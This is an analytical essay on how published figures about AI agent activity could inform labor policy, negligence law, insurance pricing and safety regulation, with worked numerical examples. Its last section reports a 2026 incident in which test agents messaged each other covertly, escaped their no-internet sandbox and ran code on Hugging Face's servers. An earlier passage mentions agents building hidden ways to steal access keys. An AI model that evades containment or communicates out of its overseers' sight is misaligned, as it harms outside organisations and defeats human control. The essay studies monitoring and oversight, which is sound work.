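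GovAI, which reviewed this bill and five others, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Part of the difficulty is that AI's effect can overlap with other causes. Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who each process 10 claims a day. Claims fall from 1,000 a day to 800, and agents let each clerk process 20. The insurer now needs 40 clerks and lays off 60. The fall in claims alone would have cut 20 jobs, and agents alone would have cut 50. AI therefore accounts for 40 or 50 of the layoffs, depending on which cause is counted first.

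| Rule for attribution | Layoffs due to AI |
|---|---|
| Count the cuts AI added after the fall in claims | 40 |
| Count the cuts AI would have caused by itself | 50 |
| Count every cut in which AI played a part | 60 |

The insurer could defend any of the three numbers. A national total that mixed them would be hard to interpret, and an employer that wanted a low figure could pick the rule that gives one.

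Employers may also decline to report AI's role. In 2025 New York began asking companies to disclose whether AI was related to their layoffs when they file notices under the state's WARN Act, which requires advance warning of large cuts. Giella reports that in the year since, no notice has cited AI. That is hard to reconcile with Challenger's national count, though AI may have caused none of the layoffs in those notices. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

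Connecticut and California offer further tests. Connecticut's requirement to address AI in layoff notices took effect in October 2026. California's SB 951, which Governor Newsom signed in September, takes effect in July 2027. It requires employers to give notice when AI is responsible for mass layoffs, relocations or terminations, and requires the state's Employment Development Department to publish a quarterly summary of jobs displaced by technology. The department must also study AI's effect on hiring, which layoff notices would not measure.

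The attribution problem is smaller if employers report facts and leave statisticians to work out the causes. Challenger and the labor data firm Lightcast already argue that an employer citing AI should name the work that AI changes. A form for every large employer, including those with no layoffs, could cover which tasks it had given to agents, when, and how many positions in each occupation it had closed or left unfilled. The insurer in the example would report 60 closed positions, a 20% fall in claims and the date its agents started, and would not have to choose between 40, 50 and 60.

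Officials could estimate how AI agents affect hiring by comparing employers. If entry-level hiring fell by 12% at insurers that used agents to handle claims and by 7% at similar insurers that did not, the difference of five percentage points would be a reasonable first estimate of the agents' effect. That estimate would be misleading if the first group had already been cutting back, so officials would also need hiring records from before those insurers adopted agents. A state could decide in advance how large a difference would trigger retraining money for claims clerks, and could use AI companies' usage figures to choose which occupations to compare first.

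## Using agent activity figures in liability and insurance

A labor agency can compare hundreds of employers, but a court usually has one operator and one loss before it. Suppose the refund shop's agent mistakenly emails a customer's records to a stranger, who uses them for a fraud that costs the customer $20,000. The customer sues the shop for negligence. The court can learn from the shop's logs how the mistake happened, but not whether a careful shop would have had an employee check each email before it went out.

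Aggregate figures could help a court judge whether a shop took reasonable care when its agent's email caused harm. The base rate, or how often agents' emails go wrong across many shops, would indicate how likely the harm was. Figures on supervision would show what other shops do, which courts generally accept as some evidence of reasonable care. The shop's insurer could also use the base rate, because it needs to know how often such losses occur to set a price.

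### Incidents per million actions

A base rate needs a measure of exposure as its denominator. Without one, incident counts can rank operators in the wrong order. In this invented example, operator A has more than twice as many incidents as operator B.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 12 | 5 |
| Unsupervised actions | 40 million | 5 million |
| Incidents per million actions | 0.3 | 1.0 |

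But each action by B's agents is over three times as likely to cause an incident as each action by A's. The total number of incidents still matters to an insurer that covers all the losses. At $20,000 an incident, A's agents would cost the insurer $240,000 and B's $100,000, so it would charge A more in total but less per action.

There are few enough incidents for luck to matter. If both operators had the same underlying rate, B would have at least five of the 17 incidents about 3% of the time. If B had one fewer incident, the chance of a gap that large would be about 9%.

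The ranking can also reverse again once the actions are split by type.

| | A: incidents / actions | A: rate per million | B: incidents / actions | B: rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions | 6 / 38 million | 0.16 | 0 / 1 million | 0 |
| Irreversible actions | 6 / 2 million | 3.0 | 5 / 4 million | 1.25 |
| All actions | 12 / 40 million | 0.3 | 5 / 5 million | 1.0 |

A's overall rate is low because its agents mostly do things like looking up orders, which rarely cause harm. They fail more than twice as often as B's on irreversible actions. If A's agents made another 40 million harmless lookups, its overall rate would halve to 0.15 without preventing any incidents.

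### When a precaution is due

Courts can use the Hand formula to judge, from the rate of a harm, whether someone took enough care. Under the formula, a precaution is required if its cost is lower than the probability of the loss multiplied by the size of the loss. Learned Hand, an American judge, set it out in 1947 in a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away.

Say human review costs $0.05 per action, which is ten seconds of an employee's time at $18 an hour, and each failure causes a loss of $20,000.

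| Failures per million actions | Expected loss per action | Is review due? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.02 | No |
| 2.5 | $0.05 | Break-even |
| 10 (irreversible actions) | $0.20 | Yes |

Operator A should have reviewed its irreversible actions, which fail at a rate of 3.0 per million, an expected loss of $0.06 each. Operator B's fail at 1.25 per million, so B did not have to review them. A court that saw only the totals would conclude that neither operator had to review anything, because both have overall rates below 2.5 per million.

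Rates by type of action therefore matter more than totals, especially when the dangerous type is rare. Irreversible actions were 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample. If ten in a million of these failed, they would add only 0.08 failures per million to the overall rate. In a million actions, reviewing the 8,000 irreversible ones would cost $400, against an expected loss of $1,600 from their failures. Reviewing all million would cost $50,000, against an expected loss of about $21,000 if the other actions failed at a rate of one per million.

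These sums assume that reviewers catch every failure. When Anthropic showed testers a dangerous command, the testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. At that catch rate, reviewing an irreversible action would prevent less than $0.03 of expected loss, so the review would not be worth its $0.05 cost. Reviewers would have to catch at least a quarter of failures to justify that cost. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, account for this in their rule for when to intervene, which compares the cost of a control with the loss it would avoid. An automated check that cost less or caught more failures could be justified even where human review was not.

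### Logs, common practice and evidence against the firm

The objection that courts decide single cases from logs, not averages, is right about establishing what happened. Even a rate of ten failures per million wouldn't prove that an agent sent a particular customer's records. But a court applying the Hand formula for negligence also needs the probability of harm, which the log of one event doesn't contain.

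The shop's own records may not reveal the failure rate either. At 200 emails a day, the shop sends 73,000 a year, and checking them all would cost $3,650. Reasonable care requires checking if there are ten failures per million emails, because the expected loss is $14,600 a year, but not if there is one per million, when the expected loss is $1,460. Even at the higher rate, the shop would have a 48% chance of a year without a failure, so such a year is weak evidence of which rate is true. A thousand such shops together would see about 730 failures a year at the higher rate and 73 at the lower one. That difference is the best argument for using aggregate figures in negligence cases, provided that they cover similar agents doing similar work.

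Logs can also be poor evidence. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes how the agent OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta. Reconstructing what the agent had done and why was not straightforward. The article also discusses a lawsuit over hiring decisions involving Workday's software. In May 2025, a court allowed the suit to proceed as a nationwide collective action. In a case like that, the pattern across applicants is important evidence.

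Common practice is a less reliable guide because a whole industry may be careless. Hand also addressed this in a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Most tugs had no radio for weather reports, but the court still held the owners responsible for not having one. Similarly, letting agents send emails unchecked would not be careful just because 90% of shops did it. To test the practice with the Hand formula, a court would need failure rates as well as figures on how many shops check.

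A firm that publishes its failure rate may also create evidence against itself. If operator A reported 3.0 failures per million irreversible actions, a claimant could use the figure to argue that those actions needed review and that A knew it. An operator that had never counted its failures would have given the claimant less evidence, so the threat of lawsuits could discourage honest counting.

One answer is a voluntary, anonymised incident database like the one NASA runs for aviation, which Trout, Koyejo and colleagues recommend in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). Senator Warner has proposed something similar in the Secure AI Development Act, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). Such a system could reveal new kinds of failure, but nobody could use anonymous, voluntary reports to calculate a particular firm's incident rate relative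 to its activity. Legislators could instead require every operator to count and file its totals, and bar claimants from using those totals while still giving them access to the logs. That would protect honest firms, but it would also withhold useful evidence from people whom agents have harmed.

### The law in December 2026

Neither the two laws that bear most directly on these questions nor the main US bill on consumer agents requires aggregate activity figures.

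| Measure | Status on December 5, 2026 | Records it calls for | Aggregate activity figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (US) | Introduced on July 21; not law | Records of an agent's actions, available to its user | None |
| AB 316 (California) | In force since January 1 | None | None |
| Revised Product Liability Directive (EU) | Due to cover products that reach the market after December 8 | Evidence that a court orders a party to disclose | None |

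Warner's AI AGENT Act would let consumers appoint agents to shop and manage accounts for them on large online platforms. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists the bill as pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. Agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and their agents would owe users duties like those of a trustee. The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would prohibit an agent from benefiting itself at the user's expense and require it to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. The shop's refund agent would fall outside these rules because it acts for the shop, not the customer.

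The registry would list who provides agents without recording how much the agents do. Platforms would also file public reports explaining why they had denied an agent access, but those reports would cover individual cases. The rate of violations could matter under the draft's clause making providers answerable for "a pattern or practice of violations" by their agents. If a provider's agents committed 500 violations, that would be one in 100,000 purchases if they had made 50 million, but one in 100 if they had made 50,000. The draft doesn't define a pattern or require providers to report how many purchases their agents make.

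The bill also does not allocate losses from an agent's mistakes among the user, the seller, the platform and the agent's provider. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for a good hotel in New York and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The June draft would set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent harm from fraud, misuse and honest mistakes. The group would have to decide which mistakes to tackle first, and rates by type of action would help it do so.

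California's AB 316 is already in force, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The refund shop could not escape liability by saying the agent sent the email on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the error, or that the agent's developer shares the fault.

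Aggregate figures could be relevant to either argument, though the law doesn't mention them. A published rate of ten failures per million emails would make it harder to call the error unforeseeable. If one developer's agents failed at the same task far more often than other developers' agents did, the shop could cite the difference as evidence of the developer's fault. The same kind of evidence could be relevant under California's general negligence rule, which requires "ordinary care", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 316.

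The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it covers AI and other software, as the legal blog Inside Privacy explains. A claimant has to show a defect but does not have to show carelessness, so the manufacturer could not avoid liability by showing that review cost more than it would save. Member states have until December 9 to write the directive into national law. By late summer, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), three had done so, twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps and five had made no known public progress.

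Reed Smith notes that complying with a disclosure order under the directive may require a company to compile or classify evidence instead of just handing over documents. A court could perhaps still order an agent's developer to count similar failures across its customers. But a claimant who faces "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect because of technical complexity may benefit from a presumption that the product was defective, which would reduce the need for statistics.

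Future US law could make rates more or less important. Senator Hawley announced in September that he planned a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness usually means disregarding a known risk, so a company's own failure rate could be central evidence. At a hearing the next day, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for harm no matter how careful they had been. Courts would then need the Hand formula less, but developers and their insurers would still need rates to predict what they would owe.

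### What insurers lack

Insurers have the most direct need for these figures, and several people in the industry have said that the data is missing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout and colleagues, calls the risk from the most advanced agents "largely unpriced and invisible". Its co-authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, though their employers have not necessarily endorsed the paper. Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures agents and would gain from a larger market.

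Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports the company's finding that more than 90% of insurers' agent exposure may come from policies never designed for agents. Those policies don't explicitly include or exclude the risk, so insurers may have to pay for losses they never priced. Some have responded by refusing cover, and Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, describes AI exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. The refund shop could discover after the fraud that its policy doesn't cover the agent's email.

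Insurers have little claims data to use in setting prices. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that deploy AI barely appear. In a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited by Rosanes, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered AI-related losses. The survey shows that losses are occurring, but calculating a loss rate would also require the number of clients and the amount of agent activity.

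Insurers that set prices from even a good average would misprice many customers. Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 episodes of agent work, because there are no claim histories for agent insurance yet. Prices based only on which AI product a customer used were wrong by $17,700 on average. Prices that also took account of the customer, the task and the agent's recorded actions were wrong by $569. The simulated losses came from the researchers' own rules, so the improvement may be much smaller with real claims. A separate test measured how well their score ranked agents' records by danger. Leaving irreversibility out of the score worsened the ranking more than leaving out any other factor.

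Past losses may also be a poor guide to future ones because agents change quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, agents can handle tasks eight times as long after a year, so last year's loss rate would describe much simpler work. The report therefore recommends using performance tests to help set prices, much as cyber insurers use simulated attacks. It also suggests that insurers work with AI companies to track how much each customer uses AI, and build a shared incident database. The database would supply the numerator of the loss rate, and the usage data would supply the denominator.

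Insurers can collect most of this privately. They are starting to examine what agents have permission to do, what safeguards precede high-impact actions, and whether the customer can detect abnormal behaviour, according to the risk analytics firm CyberCube in Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* adds that insurers are beginning to distinguish supervised AI from fully autonomous systems. An insurer setting the refund shop's premium would learn more from the shop's $50 limit and its email checks than from a national total of unsupervised actions.

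Market-wide totals are more useful for judging how many customers could have losses at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could affect many businesses. Suppose an insurer covers 300 firms that use the same model, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about three claims a year and will almost never get ten. If every loss comes from a fault in the shared model that hits all 300 firms at once, the insurer will on average have no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $300 million of claims in the other.

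The average cost is $3 million a year in both cases, so the incident rate alone would not distinguish them. Trout and colleagues want insurers to track their exposure to advanced AI across all their policies. They also want the Council of Lloyd's, which governs the London insurance market, to track exposure across the whole market. This would require totals that show how much activity depends on each model, which a single count of agent actions does not provide.

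## Testing whether a figure is too coarse

A single national average can mislead a safety regulator more seriously than an insurer, because it can barely change while people stop supervising the agents that could do the most harm. Suppose a country's agents take a billion actions a month, a million of which change hospital patients' medication orders. If hospital staff check 90% of those changes in January but only 10% in June, 800,000 more go unchecked in June, yet the national human-involvement share falls by just 0.08 percentage points. A bulletin that rounded to whole percentages would probably show no change.

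Critics have good reasons to expect this pattern. Irreversible actions made up only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample. Software engineering made up nearly half of that sample, and no other field exceeded a few percent. As Anthropic points out, software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. A total therefore mostly reflects the work where supervision is easiest. Anthropic warned that its own reassuring averages "can obscure deployments at the frontier".

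A steady average could even do harm if a regulator takes it as a sign that oversight is intact and does nothing. For the regulator in the earlier example, who puts the probability of eroded oversight at 20%, the expected loss per case is 20 from doing nothing and 16 from inspecting every company.

### A changing mix of uses

An average can also move in the wrong direction. In this invented example, people become less involved in both kinds of work, but their average involvement across all the work rises.

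| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Coding's share of agent activity | 80% | 50% |
| Human involvement in coding | 60% | 50% |
| Human involvement in other work | 95% | 90% |
| Human involvement overall | 67% | 70% |
| Overall, if coding had stayed at 80% of activity | 67% | 58% |

The total rises because work in which people are usually involved now makes up a larger share of what agents do. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. A publisher can avoid it by holding the mix of work constant, much as a price index follows a fixed basket of goods. Human involvement then falls whichever mix is chosen, by nine points if coding is held at 80% of activity and by 7.5 points (from 77.5% to 70%) if it is held at 50%.

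The example is realistic, since Anthropic expects agents to spread from software into other fields. The same thing can happen within a category. In Anthropic's sample, human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. If the sample contained only these two kinds of task, complex tasks would have to make up 70% of calls to produce the overall figure of 73%. If that share fell to 50%, the overall figure would rise to 77% without anyone supervising any task more closely. A breakdown by sector would not show this unless it also separated tasks by difficulty.

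Percentages also don't show growth in total activity. If activity in the table doubled from one million actions to two million, the number of actions with no human involvement would rise from 330,000 to 600,000. Publishing counts beside the percentages would solve this, though companies may regard their total volume as a trade secret.

### Errors in the classifier

The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes marked a person as involved when no one was. Anthropic's manual checks showed that Claude was nearly always right when it found no involvement. Involvement is hard to judge partly because a record can contain the words of someone who isn't steering the agent, such as a user whose messages the agent moderates.

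Because the errors run almost entirely in one direction, they are easy to correct for. Let *e* be the false rate, meaning the fraction of calls without human involvement that the classifier marks as having some. The observed share consists of the true share plus these mistakes:

observed = true + *e* × (1 − true)

Rearranging gives:

true = (observed − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

The table applies the correction to three of Anthropic's figures, using invented false rates.

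| False rate | All tool calls | Simplest tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (as published) | 73% | 87% | 67% |
| 10% | 70% | 86% | 63% |
| 30% | 61% | 81% | 53% |

The correction lowers every figure, especially the one for complex tasks. At a false rate of 30%, the gap between simple and complex tasks grows from 20 points to 29. The published figures would then understate how much human involvement drops in complex work.

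Errors also affect trends. If the false rate stays at 30%, a true fall of ten points appears as a fall of seven in the published figure. If the false rate changes, the published figure can change even when supervision has not. With the true share fixed at 70%, a rise in the false rate from 10% to 30% would lift the published share from 73% to 79%. The false rate could rise because a company replaced its classifier or because its customers ran more agents that moderate messages.

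A publisher that states an error rate has to say what it is a percentage of. For its June follow-up, Anthropic compared a classifier's labels with automatic records of Claude Code sessions. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. If exactly 90% of the labels of human involvement were right, the true share of calls involving a human would be 73% × 0.9, or 66%. The classifier would then have wrongly marked 21% of the calls that involved nobody. If it had wrongly marked 10% of those calls instead, the true share would be 70%, so "an error of 10%" could mean either figure.

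Reviewers could estimate the false rate quickly. Suppose they select 200 calls they know involved no person, such as overnight automated runs, and find that the classifier marked 40 of them as involving one. The false rate is then about 20%, give or take 5.5 points, and the true share is between about 64% and 68%. Privacy is a larger obstacle than effort. Anthropic cannot read its customers' records by hand, so it validated its classifications against internal data where it could. The false rate for its own staff's agents may differ from the rate for agents at a hospital or a bank.

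### What the publisher counts and what it drops

Anthropic drew its February sample from individual tool calls, so tasks with more calls were more likely to appear. Anthropic acknowledges that this overrepresents work such as software engineering, where an agent may edit files repeatedly.

The same activity can produce three correct figures for human involvement, of which only the lowest would alarm a safety regulator. Suppose a coding task takes 100 calls and an office task takes six. Six coding tasks then produce 600 calls, as do 100 office tasks. If people are involved in 50% of the coding calls and 90% of the office calls, they are involved in 70% of all calls. If the publisher instead averages the shares for each task, the figure is 88%, because nearly all the tasks are office tasks. And if ten of the 1,200 calls are irreversible and people are involved in two of them, the share for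 irreversible calls is 20%.

Figures on computing power have the same problem. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model. The 6% of computing power it devoted to safety therefore does not directly measure its effort on safety.

An average can hide dangerous actions even within a narrow group of similar ones. In the February study, Claude scored tool calls for risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (substantial harm), and Anthropic published the average for each cluster of similar calls. A cluster in which 90 calls scored 1 and ten scored 10 would average 1.9, barely above the 1.7 for agents that send meeting reminders. Publishing the share of calls that score 8 or more would reveal the ten dangerous calls.

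The highest risk scores are also hard to interpret. In the riskiest cluster Anthropic lists, which has an average score of 6.0, agents build hidden ways to steal the keys that give access to software services. Anthropic believes that many of these calls come from security tests, but it cannot tell a test from a real attack. A regulator would overestimate the problem by counting every high score as a danger, but could miss an actual theft by dismissing them all as tests.

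Published results leave out some activity. Anthropic drops clusters with too few calls or customers, and notes that tasks only a few customers perform will not appear. OpenAI's chart of agents' success rates omits points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Suppose a publisher required at least 50 customers per cluster, and 40 water companies let agents adjust chemical doses with nobody watching. Their cluster would be missing from the results no matter how many adjustments the agents made.

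Publishers have good reason to set such minimums. If only three hospitals used agents for some task, and a publisher reported 900 unsupervised actions among them, two of the hospitals could combine their counts and subtract them from 900 to find the third's.

Merging small clusters into larger ones protects privacy but makes risky activity harder to see. Suppose the 40 water companies account for 1,000 of the 10,000 calls made by utilities of all kinds, with no person involved in any of them, and people are involved in 95% of the other 9,000. The merged rate of human involvement is 85.5%, which looks reassuring even though the total includes 1,000 unsupervised changes to drinking water. A publisher could at least state how many calls it dropped and how risky they were, and give the details to a regulator in confidence. METR did something similar in its assessment of Anthropic by including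 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

### Measures near their ceiling

Some figures are too coarse because they are already close to their maximum. Pistillo and colleagues argue that measures of how much work AI does, such as its share of code, have reached their limit or soon will. At Anthropic, AI writes more than 90% of the code that engineers merge into the company's codebase. At exactly 90%, AI writes nine lines for every line a person writes. If it wrote 36 lines instead, its share would be 97.3%. AI's output relative to people's would have quadrupled, but the published figure would have risen by only about seven points.

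A ratio of agent work to human work has no upper limit, but one large project can dominate it. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on it, and the paper estimates that one person would need at least 3,500 years of full-time reading to read the text they produced. If all the agents ran the whole time, they worked the equivalent of about 110,000 eight-hour days. In a research organisation of 1,000 people who each work 20 days a month, that project alone would add 5.5 to the month's ratio of agent workdays to human workdays, which is close to OpenAI's entire ratio of 5.7 in November.

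Other critics doubt that AI's share of work was ever a good measure. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, Ryan Greenblatt examined whether this was true at Anthropic in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. He estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged code, but closer to 90% of all code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once. Only a minority of teams had AI writing 90% of their merged code.

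The share of Anthropic's merged code written by AI has since passed 90%, but Greenblatt's main objection still applies. Nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a gain in productivity, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. He guessed that AI would less than double engineers' productivity at a company where it wrote 90% of the code. A reader commented on Redwood Research's site that the fraction of work done by AI is "relatively useless" because AI changes which work a company does.

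Greenblatt prefers to ask how much faster employees would have to work without AI for the company to be equally well off. That answer is harder to get than a share of code, and it can be just as misleading if the question is vague. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing around four times as much output with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had not made clear what the figure meant. He guessed that the speedup was about 1.55x.

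This difference would matter to a regulator. In Greenblatt's rough model, speeding up staff by some factor speeds up research by that factor to the power 0.55. Research accounts for two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs account for the rest. A staff speedup of 4 would then make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, while a speedup of 1.55 would make it about 1.2 times as fast. A regulator who intended to act when AI progress became 1.5 times as fast would need to know exactly what Anthropic had asked its staff.

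The best reply to these critics is that an imperfect measure can still be informative. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code as before, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, calculated that this increase still implies coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. That result assumes each line is as good and as concise as lines written before 2025, which Greenblatt's point about low-value code calls into question. Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Greenblatt does think AI's share of merged code has some predictive value and might be worth tracking because it is easy to measure.

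OpenAI considers the amount of code easy to gather but hard to interpret. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main limit on progress. When AI's share of code is near 100%, a publisher could learn more by tracking those tasks.

### Automated research inside an average

Anthropic estimates that AI leads 26% of its research and development. That is far below the maximum, but AI could still lead every task in some lines of research, which is what Pistillo and colleagues worry about. Suppose a company has 40 lines of research, each made up of the same ten types of task, such as choosing an experiment, writing the code and analysing the results. AI leads 104 of the 400 tasks, or 26%.

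| | AI-led tasks spread out | AI-led tasks concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| AI-led share of all tasks | 26% | 26% |
| AI-led share of each type of task | 25% to 28% | 25% to 28% |
| Lines of research in which AI leads every task | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

In the concentrated case, ten lines of research could advance from idea to result with people only supervising and approving. A misaligned agent would have far more opportunity there than in a line where people lead seven or eight of the ten tasks. Yet the company-wide share and the share for every type of task are the same in both cases, so the separate flag that Pistillo and colleagues propose for wholly AI-led lines is needed to reveal the difference.

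Anthropic already has much of the data for a breakdown by type. IT之家 reports that the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most detailed level. To flag a line of work led wholly by AI, Anthropic would also need to link each task to its project, because a sample of separate tasks does not show who did the rest of the work.

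The flag could also expose trade secrets, since competitors could learn from a list of automated lines where a company had found automation worthwhile. The company could publish only the number of such lines and give the list to a regulator. The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to bring in could check that number.

### What a finer figure costs

Critics and defenders of these figures largely agree on how to improve them, but each improvement has a price.

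| Improvement | Cost in privacy or secrecy | Cost in effort |
|---|---|---|
| Publish distributions and extreme values | An extreme value may identify one customer | Low for the calculation; higher for separating tests from real use |
| Break figures down by sector and consequence | High wherever a group has few members | A larger sample, and a classifier that recognises consequences |
| Fix definitions and the mix of uses | Almost none | Calculating both old and new versions whenever either changes |
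| State the classifier's error | Low if reviewers use the company's own records | Checking a few hundred records, and repeating this for each new classifier |
| Flag wholly AI-led lines of research | May reveal a company's research strategy | Linking every task to its project |

Fixing definitions is the best place to start because it takes the least effort and makes the other improvements comparable across companies. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a standard list of research tasks, partly because forecasts of AI progress rely heavily on things that are easy to measure. OpenAI has used the list to classify how its researchers use agents, while Anthropic adopted Epoch AI's automation levels but sorted its tasks into its own categories. Even with a shared list, two companies' figures would not be comparable if one counted tasks and the other, like OpenAI, counted the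 text its agents write.

Breaking figures down into small groups requires a large sample. Dividing the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls in Anthropic's February sample among 20 sectors and five levels of difficulty would leave an average of 80 in each group. If people were involved in half of a group's calls, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, so a fall from 50% to 40% could easily be chance. Halving the margin would take four times as many calls. A company with access to all of its records could instead sample irreversible calls more heavily, as long as it adjusted for this when calculating the total.

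These drawbacks are a reason to choose a few breakdowns that match actual decisions. A health regulator, for example, needs to know the share of irreversible actions in hospitals that involve a human, and has little use for the other 99 groups. The figures are still worth collecting. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that better access to indicators of automated AI research would be valuable even though the evidence is hard to interpret.

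That one breakdown would have revealed the problem with medication orders if someone had created a category for hospitals before hospitals handed the orders to agents. The objection remains strong for uses that are new or confined to a few organisations. Samples contain too few actions from these uses for a reliable estimate, and publishing the results could identify the organisations. A regulator would need confidential reports or inspections to find such uses. No breakdown can include activity the publisher never sees, such as that of agents running on downloaded models. If those agents accounted for 20% of a country's agent activity, and companies reported human involvement in 70% of the rest, the national share with human involvement could be from 56% to 76%.

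## Testing whether a figure arrives in time

Even a figure with the right breakdown is useless as a warning if it arrives after the harm. A figure gives early warning only if three delays add up to less than the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm. Measurement delay is the time from agents' activity to a count of it, publication delay is the time from the count to its release, and response delay is the time from the release to action by someone who can reduce the danger.

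In the refund shop's case, approvals stopped in January and the fraud began five months later, in June. If an industry body took one month to count approvals and three to publish the count, and shops took two more to react, they would react in July, a month too late. If it published after one month instead of three, they would react in May.

### The age of a published figure

Readers rely on a regular report until the next one comes out, so its figures keep ageing while they are in use. If a report covers January to June and appears at the end of September, its average observation dates from the end of March and is six months old at publication. Just before the next report, at the end of the following March, that observation is twelve months old. If activity doubles every six months, the true level is about twice the published one when the report comes out and about four times the published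 one just before the next report.

The table compares this schedule with three others, assuming the same growth.

| Period covered | Publication delay | Average age at release, and just before the next report | True level as a multiple of the published one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | Three months | 6 and 12 months | 2.0, then 4.0 |
| Six months | One month | 4 and 10 months | 1.6, then 3.2 |
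| One month | Three months | 3.5 and 4.5 months | 1.5, then 1.7 |
| One month | One month | 1.5 and 2.5 months | 1.2, then 1.3 |

Monthly reports released after three months are more accurate throughout than half-yearly reports released after one. An agency that can make only one improvement should therefore publish more often rather than sooner.

Some activity inside AI companies grows faster than this. OpenAI's ratio of agent workdays to human workdays nearly doubled between mid-August and November. If activity doubled every three months, the half-yearly report's figure would be too low by a factor of four at release and sixteen by the time the next report was due. Companies' own reports are not much more frequent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company issues risk reports every three to six months and has begun to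 publish separate reports on model behaviour more often.

### What came before the 2026 incidents

In 2026, agents that several AI companies were testing or using internally got into outside organisations' systems. These incidents can be used to test whether published figures could have given a warning. The best documented incident involved Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests in which its agents were supposed to have no internet access and, for the most part, no contact with each other. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the date of the June 27 alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

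| Date | Event | Days from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents in a shared internal service | 60 before |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet without permission; around this time, a team at OpenAI notices such behaviour | 46 before |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue | 14 before |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident, then rebuilds the service and resumes testing | 6 before |
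| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and start exchanging messages again | 3 before |
| July 11 | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers | 0 |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 8 after |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in the breach | 10 after |

A half-yearly report covering January to June, published at the end of September, would have appeared 81 days after the breach. A monthly report covering May, published at the end of June, would have left 11 days to react.

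No published activity figure is known to have changed before the breach. Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI companies released figures on their internal agents only sporadically, so the public record cannot show whether a regularly published figure would have changed. The hours worked by OpenAI's research agents overtook those of its research staff in June, but OpenAI did not publish that figure until September. Figures on customers' use of agents would not have helped either, because the agents involved in the breach were in training or being tested.

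More specific figures did rise. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways around the rules and communicated without authorisation. OpenAI calculated these rates only afterwards, using monitoring software it had improved with hindsight. The signs were therefore in its records, but it is unclear how many the software available in May would have caught.

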